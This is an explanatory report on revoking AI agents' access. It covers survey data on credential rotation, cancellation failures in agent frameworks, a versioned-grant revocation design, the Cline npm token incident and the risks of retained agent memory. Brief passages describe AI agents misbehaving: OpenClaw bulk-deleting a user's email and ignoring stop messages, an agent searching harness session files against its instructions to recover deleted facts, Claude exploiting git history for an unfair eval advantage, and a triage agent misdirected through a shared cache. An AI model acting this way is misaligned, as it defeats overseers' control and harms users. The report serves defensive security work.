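The most widely reported survey figure is that 92% of organizations fail to rotate their machine credentials (replace them with new ones and cancel the old ones) every 90 days. It comes from a survey of more than 500 security professionals by the SANS Institute, a security training organization. Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs* reports the figure this way, which makes it sound as if almost nobody rotates credentials at all.

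SANS worded it more carefully. According to the SANS Institute's *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (2026), 92% fail to rotate the majority of these credentials that often, and only 8% rotate more than 75% of them. The two figures add up to 100%, so the 92% appears to be everyone outside the best group, including organizations that don't know. Greene (2026), in *SANS 2026 ITDR Report*, adds that 59% rotate fewer than half, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that 15% don't know their rate. If these groups don't overlap, another 18% must fall in between:

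| Share of machine credentials rotated every 90 days | Organizations |
|---|---|
| More than 75% | 8% |
| From half to 75% | 18%, by subtraction |
| Fewer than half | 59% |
| Don't know | 15% |

Some of the 92% would therefore rotate most of their credentials on time. The 59% figure is more useful, and it is still bad, because it means about three in five organizations leave most of their machine credentials unchanged for more than three months. SANS had sponsors, but Greene writes that they had no role in the design or analysis.

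Rotation is an imperfect measure of revocation, though. If the web shop's company replaces the invoice agent's key every month and gives the agent the new one, any stolen copy of the old key stops working, but the agent keeps its access. Even the best 8% might never revoke any access.

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey that asked specifically about agents. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes good security practice, ran it in January 2026 and received 228 responses. Of the respondents, 20% said their organizations rotated agents' credentials continuously or at every use, which comes close to issuing a new credential for each task. Another 17% said daily or weekly, 21% said monthly or less often, 9% said rarely or never, and 33%, the largest group, didn't know.

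Baron also asked which identity agents use and let respondents choose several answers. Only 36% said agents had their own identity, while 43% reported shared or generic service accounts and 31% said agents used a person's identity. Sharing an identity makes access much harder to revoke. If the invoice agent uses the same account as the nightly backup, the company can't disable the account after the bug fix without stopping the backup. If the agent uses a developer's login, disabling it also locks out the developer.

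Most respondents were still confident that they could rapidly revoke the access of an agent that misbehaved, with 29% very confident and 35% moderately confident. But 21% relied only on manual review and intervention, and 7% had no clear way to revoke access.

The Cloud Security Alliance ran two other relevant surveys. The identity company Oasis Security commissioned one of them, which surveyed 383 professionals, according to the company's *The State of NHI and AI Security*. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Token Sprawl in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that 24% of organizations take more than a day to rotate or revoke a credential that may have leaked, and 30% take more than a day to assess a serious leak. More than 16% don't track the creation of new AI identities. Fewer than a quarter have formally adopted a written policy for creating or removing them, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's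 *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security* (2026).

The other survey, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), asked 418 professionals what happens when a company stops using an agent. While 68% said they review agents' permissions, only 21% had a formal process for decommissioning an agent, and only 19% were highly confident that they retired agents completely. The Alliance calls the permissions and credentials that old agents retain "retirement debt". A company without a process for retiring agents is unlikely to have a better one for the end of each task, which happens far more often and attracts less attention.

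One weakness of these surveys is that the companies that paid for them, Aembit (228 people) and Token Security (418 people), sell products for controlling agents' access and helped write the questions. Some questions also invite agreement. Baron reports that 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than necessary, a statement that a security professional can easily accept. The answers about specific practices, such as shared accounts, seem more trustworthy.

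The sponsors' surveys make companies look better at revoking access than the measurements do. Only 24% of organizations in the Oasis survey said they took more than a day to revoke credentials after a possible leak, whereas 74% of the credentials that Demir and colleagues were tracking still worked two weeks after the first emails. The gap is partly because the survey went to IT and security professionals, while many of the emails went to general addresses at websites that may have no security staff. Still, people tend to answer surveys by describing how a process should work, so the measurements deserve more weight. The 24% also concerns a suspected leak, when a company has the most reason to hurry, and nothing comparable prompts it to act when an agent finishes fixing a tax bug.

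### Why credentials stay in place

According to GitGuardian, teams leave credentials active mainly because they are afraid of breaking something. Over time, people copy one credential into build systems, several repositories, container images and other teams' settings. Cancelling it takes one request, but everything that uses it stops working until somebody finds and replaces each copy. GitGuardian says many teams therefore choose to "do nothing". ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates* reports a similar finding from SANS, that fear of downtime leads teams to put availability first.

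In late 2025, the Shai-Hulud 2 malware collected credentials from thousands of computers. GitGuardian analyzed the data from 6,943 of them and found that each credential that still worked appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as settings files, build results and tool caches. A developer who can't list everything that uses a credential can't tell whether revoking it would cause an outage, and leaving it alone can't cause one today.

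The fear that revoking access will break something else makes sense when credentials are shared. But if only the invoice agent uses a key, revoking it after the task ends can't break anything else. Revoking access is often hard because somebody reused an existing account at the start of the task to save time.

Ownership is another problem. When Baron asked who decides how agents log in and what they can reach, 28% named the security team, 21% developers and 19% the IT department. Only 9% named the team that manages identities, and another 9% said there was no clear owner. An agent's credentials often involve several of these groups, and each may assume that another will remove them. It is hard to know how much it matters which team is in charge, because a company can function well with developers in that role.

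Even a credential's owner may not know what access it gives. Demir and colleagues contacted a developer about exposed GitHub credentials. The developer's firmware (a device's built-in software) runs radio transmitters for drones and toys. The developer first said the credentials could only read public repositories, but then checked, found that they gave full access, and revoked them. Another site's operator blamed a developer who had since left, and one owner admitted knowing about the problem and not fixing it.

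Demir and colleagues also found that the most popular and least popular sites revoked credentials less often than those in the middle. They suggest that popular sites use the same credential in more complicated systems, while small ones lack the staff or experience. If so, small and large companies may need different kinds of help.

Managing access also takes time. In the Oasis survey, 29% of organizations spent more than 24 hours a month managing and reviewing machine identities. Baron asked how much engineering time it takes to set up and maintain a typical agent's login and credentials. A third of respondents didn't know, but about three quarters of those who gave an estimate said at least a day, and some said more than ten days. Baron suggests that teams may then use shared accounts and long-lived credentials as shortcuts. The survey doesn't test this, but it is plausible, especially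 since the person who would do the work bears little of the loss if nobody does it, as in the model of reset costs.

Developers had similar complaints before coding agents were common. *Pushed by Accident* (Krause, Klemmer and colleagues, 2023) reports on a 2021 survey of 109 developers and 2022 interviews with 14 others who had experienced a leak. In the survey, 59 developers named renewing or revoking a credential as a way to deal with a leak, but only 6 named regular rotation or short-lived credentials as a way to prevent harm. Of the 14 interviewees, 10 had revoked or replaced the leaked credential and 3 had done neither. Several described the cleanup as cumbersome, and almost all complained about the time and cost of adopting credential management tools.

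One interviewee described watching developers at the company get around such tools. When the approved process slowed them down, they created a repository under a personal account, where the company's controls didn't apply. This illustrates the objection to strict resets, but it is only one person's report, and people who agree to discuss a leak may not be typical.

Neil, Mungara and colleagues (2025), in *It Should Be Easy but*, watched 21 computer science master's students use products for storing credentials, instead of asking people about them. Nearly all had handled credentials at a company before. Each student got one of three products and had 30 minutes for each of two tasks. The first task was to move a password out of a program's code into the product and read it back from the command line. All the students did this, in 11 minutes on average.

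The second task was to supply the stored password to the program when it ran, which needed only one command. Three students ran out of time, and the average was just over 16 minutes, counting those three as 30 minutes each. The fastest student finished in about a minute, so the command was easy for anyone who found it, but the slowest successful student took 29 minutes. Twelve students searched for help beyond the product's documentation, and 14 tried a workaround. Neil and colleagues mostly blame the documentation, which lacked suitable examples and was hard to search.

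Nobody in this study had to revoke anything, and the students were new to the products, so the study mainly explains why people avoid using a vault. A developer who gives up on a vault after 20 minutes is likely to put the password back in the code, where it is much harder to revoke.

The study also barred students from using generative AI. A developer today can ask a coding agent to read the documentation, find every use of a key and write the replacement commands, so hard-to-use tools and manual effort are probably weaker excuses than they were. Agents help less with shared accounts and missing owners. An agent can find the copies of a key that it has permission to search for, but somebody still has to decide that the key is no longer needed.

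### What this does to the three positions

Supporters of full resets have good evidence that access builds up when nobody revokes it. But their safety argument depends on every episode starting with the same access, and these figures suggest that a designer can't rely on a company's revocation rule to ensure this, so someone has to check the actual credentials.

A strict policy of creating a new key for each task can leave more keys active than sharing a few permanent ones if people don't revoke every key. Suppose a company runs 200 tasks a day, its keys don't expire, and people remember to revoke 95% of them. Ten keys a day stay active, which adds up to 3,650 after a year. Per-task access therefore depends on credentials that expire by themselves or software that automatically revokes every key.

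The evidence is more awkward for people who want agents to keep their access. Their best examples are agents with continuing work, such as onboarding an employee over several weeks. But BlueFlag found that nearly half of tokens had not been used for 90 days, so those tokens weren't supporting that kind of work. Their position also relies on companies properly removing an agent's identity when it is finally finished. South described this as a job with several steps, and only 21% of organizations have a formal process for it. They are right, however, that a rule that ignores the risk of outages will meet resistance, often from the people who keep the service running.

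The middle position fits the reasons best, since revoking an agent's access doesn't break any other system when the agent has its own identity. Disabling the agent's account before deleting it, as Google Cloud advises, should also make teams less afraid to revoke access.

Most companies would have to change how they set up agents first, since only 36% of Baron's respondents reported dedicated identities. Revoking a GitHub token is also permanent, so a company that wants to be able to restore access has to block the agent at a proxy and leave the token active, at least for a while. It is then easy to forget to revoke the token later, because people rarely return to a credential once the first chance to revoke it has passed.

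## Whether stopping an agent ends its access

A team that cancels an agent's task and revokes its token at the first chance may still be far from taking back the agent's access. Cancelling the task sends the program a request to stop, and revoking the token makes one credential invalid. Taking back access, or clawback, is complete only when nothing the agent started or obtained can still act on the permission the company gave the agent.

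### How work carries on without the agent

The cause is usually a feature that somebody added on purpose. Long jobs have to survive crashes, slow suppliers and weekends, so engineers build in ways for work to continue after the program that started it has stopped. These features can become carriers, which are things that let authority outlive the process that received it. Suppose the web shop's agent, having fixed the tax bug, goes on to refund the customers who paid too much:

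| Feature | Why the company wants it | What can happen after the agent stops |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | Refund requests can wait while the payment program is busy | The payment program picks up a request an hour later |
| Automatic retry | A brief network failure doesn't leave a customer unpaid | The software sends the request again |
| Scheduled job | The agent needn't run all night to look for new overcharges | The job starts again at midnight |
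| Delegated token | A second agent can answer customers' emails | The second agent keeps working with its own token |
| Reservation | The payment company sets money aside while somebody checks the details | Any program that can confirm the reservation completes the refund |

Revoking the agent's token may not stop any of these. A service may check permission when it accepts work but not when it carries the work out. If the queue accepted a message on Monday, the program that reads it on Tuesday uses its own login, not the agent's. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, points out that a cached result can also survive after an agent loses access to its source.

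An agent that keeps its own machine, as Mackey recommends, can be easier to stop. If all its scheduled jobs and servers run on that machine, switching the machine off stops them all. An agent with a disposable sandbox has to run its continuing work somewhere else, so destroying the sandbox doesn't stop that work.

### A refund that goes through anyway

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a case in which somebody does everything that normally counts as stopping an agent, and it still isn't enough. Their version is abstract, but with refunds it would go like this:

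1. The agent asks the payment company to reserve a $40 refund. It also puts a message in a queue, telling a separate payout program to confirm the reservation.
2. A developer notices that the amount is wrong and cancels the task. The agent's software replies that the cancellation succeeded.
3. The developer revokes the agent's token.
4. The agent's process ends, and the developer can see that it has gone.
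5. The payout program reads the message and confirms the reservation, and the customer receives $40.

Everything the developer saw was accurate. The reply showed that the agent's software had accepted a request to stop, but the message was already in the queue. Nobody could use the token again, but the payment company had checked the token when making the reservation and didn't need it for the confirmation. The process had ended on the company's own computer, while the queue and the payout program ran elsewhere.

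The developer could shut down the payout program too, but in Zhu and Wang's case the program also does work that somebody else has authorized. At the web shop, the returns department might use it every day. Shutting it down would cause the kind of outage that, according to GitGuardian, makes teams afraid to revoke credentials. If the program keeps running unchanged, it will pay the agent's refund along with the legitimate ones.

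### Stop controls in real agent software

Sometimes even getting the agent to stop is difficult. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, found that OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its user's computer, was deleting her email in bulk. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Yue messaged it to stop, but couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

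Zhu and Wang cite experiments published in July as evidence that the problem is common in the software itself. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. The main tests used small programs with no language model, so the results depend only on the framework. Each program recorded exactly when an action took effect.

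In all six frameworks, at least one kind of tool completed its action after the caller had seen the task cancelled. In the five Python frameworks, this happened when a tool ran on a separate thread, which the framework couldn't interrupt, so the thread continued until it finished. In three of those frameworks, Khan also tested tools that regularly hand control back, and these stopped properly. A developer who clicks "cancel" probably doesn't know which kind of tool is running.

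Time limits failed in a similar way. In LangGraph, its JavaScript version and Microsoft's Agent Framework, an action could take effect after the caller had received a timeout error. CrewAI made the caller wait past the deadline while the action finished. Developers can design software to avoid these failures. LlamaIndex Workflows passed this test, and OpenAI's software doesn't allow a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt.

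Khan also found that when work resumes after a pause for approval, both versions of LangGraph run the interrupted step again from its beginning, so any action the step took before the pause happens twice. The web shop, for example, could pay a refund twice. Three other frameworks keep a record of completed work and didn't repeat the action.

Clicking "reject" can also come too late to stop other actions. In the five frameworks that can pause for approval before an action, only that action's branch of the work paused, while an action on a parallel branch went ahead. With real models, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. That rate is probably much higher than normal, because Khan chose tasks that tend to cause it. On an independent set of customer service tasks, the models mostly made changes one at a time.

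Khan considers a late action after cancellation less serious than a failed approval, since it usually affects only the action already under way. That seems right for a thread that finishes within seconds, but it would be wrong for a scheduled job that runs every night, which Khan didn't test. The experiments also can't measure how often such failures happen at real companies. Khan found 13 public reports of them, two about cancellation, and describes this count as a minimum.

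A company can fix part of the problem by changing how its tools run. Khan tried the same actions on Temporal, a system that keeps long jobs going through crashes. A tool that never checked in with Temporal still completed its action after cancellation, but the same tool stopped in time when it checked in regularly. Temporal also prevented the repeated action after a pause, but parallel work still went ahead during an approval pause.

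Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that every action has to pass through. It holds actions that are waiting for approval and refuses any that arrive after a cancellation. It blocked every failure that Khan measured and added about a millisecond to each change. However, it can only block actions that go through it, so in the refund example, the company would have to route the payout program through it too. SoundGate would also have to know that the refund belonged to the cancelled task.

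### Taking back a permission at its source

Zhu and Wang try to solve this larger problem, in which an agent's work has spread across several services. They treat the company's original decision, that the agent may issue refunds, as a grant with a version number. Everything that happens under the grant carries a record of that version. To take the grant back, the company's software would then do the following:

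1. It marks version 1 of the grant as retired in a central ledger. In the same step, it fixes the list of services it will have to check and the list of messages already sent under version 1.
2. It refuses to create, extend or pass on any permission under version 1. The agent can no longer get a new token or recruit a second agent, but the message in the queue can still take effect.
3. It finds every piece of work that relies on version 1. If the returns department has independently authorized the same refund, the refund can switch to that permission after a fresh check. If the refund needed both permissions, it can't continue.
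4. It has each service that can act put up a barrier. From that point in its own records, the payment company refuses any request that relies on version 1. It also provides a receipt for each request it accepted earlier.
5. It accounts for every message in transit. Each message has a unique number, and the software must establish that a known service accepted it, that a barrier stopped it or that it expired.
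6. It collects the evidence and reports that the withdrawal is finished, not finished or unknown.

The barrier in step 4 stops the late refund. Retiring the grant in the ledger isn't enough, because the payment company may not check the ledger before it pays. Each service uses the order of events in its own records to determine what came before its barrier, so the company doesn't have to compare clocks on different computers.

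Step 5 covers a gap that separate checks would miss. Suppose the web shop looks for outgoing messages, finds none, and then sends one. The payment company looks for incoming messages just before that one arrives and also finds none. Both checks are correct, even though a refund is on its way.

"Finished" here means only that no service on the list will accept another action under the agent's old permission, and that the company has a record of the actions it accepted in time. The payout program may still be running for the returns department, and any refund that the payment company accepted before its barrier still stands.

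This partly addresses the fear of outages, because the company can end the agent's authority without switching off a program that other people need. But every queue, program and service has to record which permission each piece of work depends on. Most companies would probably find this hard, because many let agents share accounts.

### How far the tests support this

Zhu and Wang tested their design with 17 constructed cases. A separate process stood in for the agent's remaining work, and its actions were harmless records in a file. In the main comparison, the process scheduled an action, acknowledged an order to cancel it, and then tried to carry it out anyway.

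| What the test did | Cases | What happened to the late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Went through both times |
| Cancelled the task and retired the grant | 1 | Went through |
| Cancelled the task, retired the grant and put up a barrier | 2 | Blocked both times |
| Restarted the ledger software after putting up the barrier | 1 | Blocked |
| Tried the action from a process that had opened the ledger before the grant's retirement | 1 | Blocked |

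The action was the same and only the response to it changed, so the comparison shows that the barrier made the difference. But the design nearly guarantees this result, since the barrier is built to refuse old permissions. The tests mainly confirm that the software does what Zhu and Wang intended, including after a restart.

Zhu and Wang's experiments involved no outside services, so they don't show whether a real payment company would provide a barrier or how long the whole process would take. Zhu and Wang also didn't test revoking tokens or ending a process, but they argue from how these work that neither is enough. The argument is convincing, and Khan's experiments on real frameworks support the related point that a cancelled task can still act.

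In two of the 17 cases, a service provided no usable evidence or had no barrier, and the result stayed unknown. Zhu and Wang argue that better software can't remove this limit. If a service can't report its pending work, can't refuse old permissions and never lets them expire, it looks the same from outside whether or not it still has a refund to pay. If the service never provides evidence, their software leaves the result as unknown indefinitely rather than changing it to "finished" after enough time has passed.

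Expiry can count as evidence if the company can rely on the service to enforce it. If the queue discards messages after an hour and the payment company releases unconfirmed reservations after a day, the web shop can be fairly sure after a day that no refund is still pending, provided nothing else has copied or extended the request. A company can choose such limits before an agent starts, which seems more realistic than persuading every supplier to build a barrier. Until suppliers offer enforced expiry or a barrier, companies will probably have to report "unknown" for many agents that work through outside services. The team then at least knows to contact the payment company instead of closing the ticket.

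### Actions that revocation cannot undo

How much revoking access helps also depends on how far an action has got. Zhou and Zhang explain that revoking access to a data source stops the agent from reading it in future, but the agent's software may already hold a copy. Once the agent has submitted a request to another service, only that service can prevent the result. Revocation also can't recall information that has already reached someone. If the refund agent has emailed a list of customers to the wrong address, the recipient will still have the list even after the company deletes all the agent's credentials.

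Requests with uncertain outcomes are harder to manage. Suppose the agent requests a refund and gets no reply before the time limit. Revoking its permission prevents another attempt, but doesn't show whether the payment company completed the original request. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping a record of the request and treating the request's share of the budget as possibly spent until the payment company confirms what happened.

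Ordinary software can often retry safely by attaching the same identifying number to each attempt, so that the service recognizes a repeat. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may respond to a timeout by changing its plan. If a $40 refund went through but the agent replaces it with two refunds of $20, the payment company may treat these as new requests and pay the customer $80. A team that stops the agent at this point therefore has to ask the payment company about every attempt.

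### The token that Cline missed

A security incident at Cline, an open-source coding assistant, shows that access can remain after a team removes the agent that exposed it. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) gives the fullest timeline.

In December 2025, Cline's maintainers set up an agent to answer new bug reports on GitHub. They limited its GitHub token, and it couldn't read the tokens that Cline used to publish new versions. However, the agent's job shared a cache with the nightly job that published test versions, which did have those tokens, and they also worked for ordinary releases. Anyone who could misdirect the agent might therefore use the cache to reach a job with much more access.

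The cache contained files, not permission, so it wasn't a carrier in the usual sense. But it let the agent's work affect a more privileged job after the agent had stopped. Giving the agent a new machine for every bug report wouldn't have prevented this, because the cache was stored outside the machine.

A security researcher reported the weakness on 1 January 2026 and published it on 9 February. Within 30 minutes, the maintainers had removed the agent's job and stopped the publishing jobs from using the cache. They also replaced their credentials, then replaced them again on 11 February after hearing that some of the old ones might still work. But they had revoked the wrong token for npm, the public registry developers install JavaScript packages from, and an old one remained valid.

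On 17 February, somebody used the token to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line program. OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) reports that this version also installed OpenClaw on the user's computer. The unauthorized version was available for about eight hours, and The Hacker News (2026) reports roughly 4,000 downloads. OSV rates the severity as low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the rest of the program was unchanged, but the attacker could have used the same token to publish much more harmful code.

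By then the agent's job had been gone for eight days. The maintainers had dealt with the agent and the cache and were clearly trying to revoke the tokens, whereas many credentials elsewhere stay active through neglect. They made one mistake in a list of things to replace, which is easy to do. If a team has ten tokens to revoke, a 95% chance of handling each one correctly, and mistakes are independent, its chance of getting all ten right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

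A safer way of publishing doesn't help while an old token still works. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* suggests that the maintainers already had a more trustworthy publishing process and that the attacker bypassed it with a long-lived token. OSV mentions the move to publishing with an identity for each job only as Cline's response to the attack. The attacker needed only the old token, whether or not the safer process was already in place.

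A similar failure occurred in October involving LiteLLM, software that connects programs to many language models. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), attackers used an unrevoked master key to steal GitHub tokens, then published a malicious release that stole more credentials. Revoking only the master key at that point would not have ended the attackers' access, because the stolen tokens were separate credentials.

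Snyk advises teams to verify that every old token has stopped working. The team has to try each old token and see whether the service refuses it, because an old token may still be valid even when the new one works. This should take only a few seconds per token if somebody has kept a list.

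## What retained memory is worth and what it carries over

A team that has checked every old token still has to decide what to do with the agent's notes, logs and saved procedures. The usual argument for keeping them is task continuity, meaning that the next episode goes better if the agent remembers the last one. Several groups tested this in 2026, and the benefit turned out to depend mostly on whether the next task needs something the agent couldn't work out again from the code.

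### Tasks that depend on an earlier session

*DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) tests agents on coding tasks that they can rarely pass without memory. In an early session, for example, a reviewer says that all future code in one module must contain a specific marker. In a later session, the agent must add new code to that module, and a hidden test checks for the marker, which appears nowhere in the files or the new instructions.

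Without memory, the agent passed 21 of 180 tests. It passed 82 with a word-for-word log of earlier events, and 97 with a commercial memory service that stored the text unchanged. The difference between the last two scores may be due to chance, but both are roughly four to five times the score without memory.

The invoice agent would be in this position if a developer told it never to change invoices from before April and nobody wrote the rule down. The next agent would need the rule, but a line in the project's documentation would work as well as the last agent's memory, and people could see and correct it there.

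### Ordinary coding tasks

Memory helps much less when the answer is already in the repository. *VibeMemBench* (2026) covers 111 tasks from 90 repositories, including bug fixes and new features. It kept only tasks where a lesson from earlier work in the same repository had helped one model. Five other models then tried each task four times with the same lesson and four times without it.

| Model | Solved without memory | Solved with the lesson | Average steps |
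|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4-pro | 67.1% | 67.1% | 50.3 → 47.6 |
| glm-5 | 55.0% | 57.4% | 77.1 → 66.2 |
| glm-5.2 | 76.8% | 80.4% | 68.2 → 61.0 |
| kimi-k2.7-code | 69.8% | 74.3% | 56.0 → 53.8 |
| qwen3.8-max | 79.1% | 80.2% | 52.9 → 50.6 |

Each of these gains on its own could be due to chance, even though the tasks were chosen because memory had helped with them before. The reduction in steps looks more consistent, but some of it may have nothing to do with memory. When deepseek-v4-pro received a passage of everyday sentences with no software content, it took 3.2 fewer steps, a slightly larger reduction than with the real lesson.

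Those lessons also came from a careful selection process. When four existing memory systems had to find something useful in the same history, 11 of the 12 combinations of system and model did no better than having no memory. The worst combination's success rate was 5.5 percentage points lower than with no memory. That was the only clear effect among the 12, and one such result in 12 could be luck.

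Many teams keep a simpler kind of memory, an instruction file in the repository with a name like AGENTS.md. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four coding agents on 300 tasks from popular repositories and 138 from less known ones. Model-generated files slightly lowered the success rate in both sets, though not significantly, and raised the cost by 20% and 23%. Developer-written files raised success by 2.4%, which could also be chance. With these files, the average cost of a task for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from $1.15 to $1.30.

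The agents followed the files, which led them to explore and test more. General overviews of the repository didn't help, so Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only necessary instructions that the project's README file lacks. The models they tested are now about a year old, but *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no measurable gain in correctness on three Python repositories. That test could have missed a gain of up to 10 or 15 percentage points. One way of supplying the files did reduce wasted test runs.

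An agent may also ignore the memory it has. In *Delivery, Not Storage*, Saha (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 four relevant notes, tools for reading them and instructions to use them. The agent opened none of them in 114 turns. In two other runs, software inserted the notes automatically, and the agent finished in 95 and 102 turns at a slightly lower cost. Three runs are too few to establish a saving, and Saha was testing his own tool. Still, a team that keeps an agent's notes can't assume the agent reads them.

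### When memory makes an agent worse

*Always-On Agents* describes a "baseline-beats-memory" finding, in which agents with specialized memory do worse than agents with a much simpler setup or no memory. Two of the studies behind it show how this happens.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, gave agents series of related problems in six fields, including sales forecasting, poker and searching an unfamiliar database. Each agent worked through a series once with its earlier experience and once starting every problem from nothing. The researchers then calculated how much of the possible improvement the experience had produced:

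*gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)*

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has achieved 15 of the 60 points it had left to gain, so its gain is 25%. The best result was 25.4%, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached by keeping the whole history in its context, at an average cost of $30.40 per series. With GPT-5.4, keeping the whole history gave a gain of 20.1% for $18.40, while a system that maintains a playbook of lessons gave 8.6% for $62.80.

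Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history beats dedicated memory systems. This is slightly too sweeping, because with GPT-5.4 one such system, Mem0, matched plain history's gain at almost the same cost, though its overall score was lower. Experience helped all 12 setups on average. But the best setup gained most in sales forecasting and monitoring radio signals, and almost nothing in coding, which fits the results from repositories.

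Experience can also go out of date. Halfway through the database series, the researchers renamed tables and changed how the data was stored. Agents often kept incorrect early beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that rewrite their lessons as they gain experience. It used ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. On 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory, its average success rate fell from 58.5% to 55.1% after one round of turning correct solutions into lessons, and to 38.5% after ten rounds.

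Newer models that managed their own memory improved at first, then declined:

| Model | No memory | Best result with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Only Claude Sonnet 5 still benefited from memory at the end. A team that tests its agent's memory in the first few weeks could therefore see a benefit that later disappears.

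Most of the damage came from the rewriting. In a related test, GPT-5.4 scored 43.2% with continually rewritten lessons, 64.0% when it could add and delete lessons but not edit them, and 76.6% with the raw records of earlier attempts. The rewritten lessons mixed up different kinds of problem or lost the conditions under which they applied. "Load the sample orders before running the tax tests" might become "Load the sample orders first", and the next agent would load them into something unrelated to tax.

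This complicates security, because raw records are also the kind of memory most likely to contain an access token that some program printed, and they are too long for anyone to check. When run without memory, the models in *VibeMemBench* wrote an average of 15,000 to 55,000 tokens of text per task (very roughly 11,000 to 41,000 words), and a full log also includes everything the agent read.

### Clearing the context is a different kind of reset

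Some of the confusion about resets arises because "reset" can also mean clearing a model's context window. When a long job fills the window, there are two common ways to continue. In compaction, software replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, and the same agent continues. In a context reset, a new agent starts with an empty window and a file that describes the work so far.

Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early when it seemed to be nearing its context limit. Compaction didn't fix this well enough, so Anthropic added context resets, which did. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't have this problem, and Anthropic removed the resets, which it later called "dead weight".

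This isn't evidence against revoking credentials. A context reset changes which text the model can see but doesn't affect the agent's access tokens. These resets also happened mid-job, when the agent still needed its access.

A better model could also do without the context reset, which made up for a weakness in one model. But revocation limits what an agent, or an attacker who misdirects it, can do with leftover access, and a more capable model can do more with the same token. Anthropic therefore dropped the context resets but kept credentials out of the sandbox.

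### How memory can weaken a clawback

Suppose the web shop's company has revoked everything the refund agent had, but has kept its memory. Four kinds of content could still cause trouble:

| What the memory contains | What could happen | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of a key | The key still works if the company only disconnected the agent from it | Revoking the key at the service that issued it |
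| "Finance has approved refunds up to $100" | A later agent treats an old approval as current | A payment system that checks current approvals |
| A saved script that issues refunds | A later agent runs it with the new task's credentials | Permissions that don't allow refunds in the new task |
| An instruction that an attacker planted | A later agent follows it | Clearing or reviewing the memory, and narrow permissions |

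Only the first of these uses the old credential. In the other three, the company may have fully revoked the old access, but the agent's memory still affects how it uses its new access. Issuing a new key for every task therefore doesn't protect the company from a bad instruction that the agent saved during an earlier task.

Retained memory can cause harm even without an attacker. *Always-On Agents* cites work by Xu and colleagues (2026) on how routine interactions can gradually lead an agent to ask for confirmation less often and do more without asking. It also cites Liu and colleagues (2026), who found that biased judgments in stored records spread to later agents that shared the memory, and that no level of contamination was safe.

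Singh measured how often agents misapply what they remember. Across the setups in an earlier round of tests, agents used outdated information in 20% of 3,780 checks and applied information outside its scope in 17% of 2,268. These checks concerned code and reviewers' rules, so they don't show how often an agent would act on an expired permission. But an agent that applies a reviewer's rule to the wrong module could plausibly apply an approval to the wrong task.

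Clearing a memory can also fail without anyone noticing. In another experiment, Saha showed Claude Haiku 4.5 ten invented facts, including a code for a build freeze, then deleted the file that contained them and forced the software to compact the conversation 108 times. The facts disappeared at the first summary and were missing from 106 of the 108 summaries. But by the end, the agent was going against its instructions by searching the harness's session files on disk and piecing the facts together again. A password among those facts would have seemed to be gone while the agent could still reach a copy. Keeping session logs outside the sandbox, as Managed Agents does, helps only if the agent has no other way to read them.

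### Finished work as a kind of memory

An agent can learn from earlier episodes even without a notes file. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes internal tests in which Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the git history (the record of saved changes to the code) from earlier trials. The article doesn't report how large the advantage was. Anthropic recommends starting every trial in a clean environment, partly to prevent this and partly because leftover files can make several trials fail together.

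An agent working on the web shop does well to read the git history, which often explains odd lines of code. But because of that history, the agent doesn't start from nothing after a team clears its context and notes. As Takashita's list of tools suggested, commits outlast most resets. They can also preserve access, because git keeps old versions of files. If an agent commits a file containing a key and somebody later deletes the file, the next agent can still find the key in the history.

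### A short handover file

A team can keep most of the continuity between episodes by passing a short file from one to the next. ZenML's *LLMOps database* describes such an arrangement at Anthropic. In the first session, the agent writes a script that starts the app, begins a progress file of completed work, and makes a first commit. Later sessions start from these.

The file can point to details instead of repeating them. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) gives the example of reducing a report on a failed test to the test's name, the key lines of the error, the files that probably caused it and a link to the full log. The invoice agent's file might record that the tax fix is finished, that the tests need the sample orders, and where a developer can find the log, but it would contain no keys or approvals.

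A person could read this in about a minute, but at 200 tasks a day that would take more than three hours, so a program would have to do most of the checking. Software can search a short file for anything that looks like a token and reject it. It is much worse at recognizing a planted instruction that reads like ordinary advice, so a person should probably still read any new line that tells future agents what to do.

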